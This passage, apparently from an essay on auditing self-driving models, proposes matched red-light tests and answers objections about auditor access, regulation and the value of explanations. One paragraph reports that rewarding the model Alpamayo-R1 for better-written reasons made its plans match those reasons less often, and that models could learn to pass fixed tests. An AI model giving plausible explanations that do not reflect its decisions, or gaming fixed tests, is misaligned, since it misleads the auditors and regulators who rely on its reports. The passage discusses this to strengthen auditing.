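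The main test would take 50 hours of driving, with 300 approaches to red lights and 300 to green lights at five minutes each. The result applies only to the conditions tested, so good performance on clear roads in daylight is not evidence of good performance with dimmed lights at night.

### Three objections

An outside auditor may not have access to the model, and replaying an incident requires the company's software and sensor data. Tesla's confidentiality requests show how reluctant a company may be to publish even a description of them. But the company can run the replays itself under supervision, using altered scenes that the auditor chooses on the spot.

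Regulators can also compel companies to provide information. In its letter to Tesla, NHTSA warned of penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day for failing to answer fully. Waymo's recall report shows that a company can explain a fault clearly without publishing its code.

Companies might also train their models to give explanations that auditors like. This can happen without intent to deceive. For example, rewarding *Alpamayo-R1* for better-written reasons made its plans match those reasons less often. An auditor who grades explanations by how sensible they sound would encourage the same mismatch. It is better to treat each explanation as a prediction and test it by changing the traffic light. A model could learn to pass a fixed set of these tests too, so the scenes should be new each time.

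The last objection is that these explanations are unnecessary, because the matched test doesn't need them to measure how often a car runs red lights. This is largely right for deciding whether a car is safe enough to drive. A car that fails the test shouldn't be approved because its failures are well explained, and a car that stops reliably is safe at red lights even if nobody understands how it works.

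Explanations are more useful for repairing a fault and for deciding what to test next. Counting violations would have shown that Waymo's cars were passing school buses, but not that they had stopped first and then tried to get out of the way. That detail led to a specific repair, and it suggests a test in which a car waits behind a bus for different lengths of time while the predicted movement of the bus changes. The exchange in Austin suggests another test, in which a remote worker gives the wrong answer. Either situation might take a very long time to arise by chance in a general driving test.
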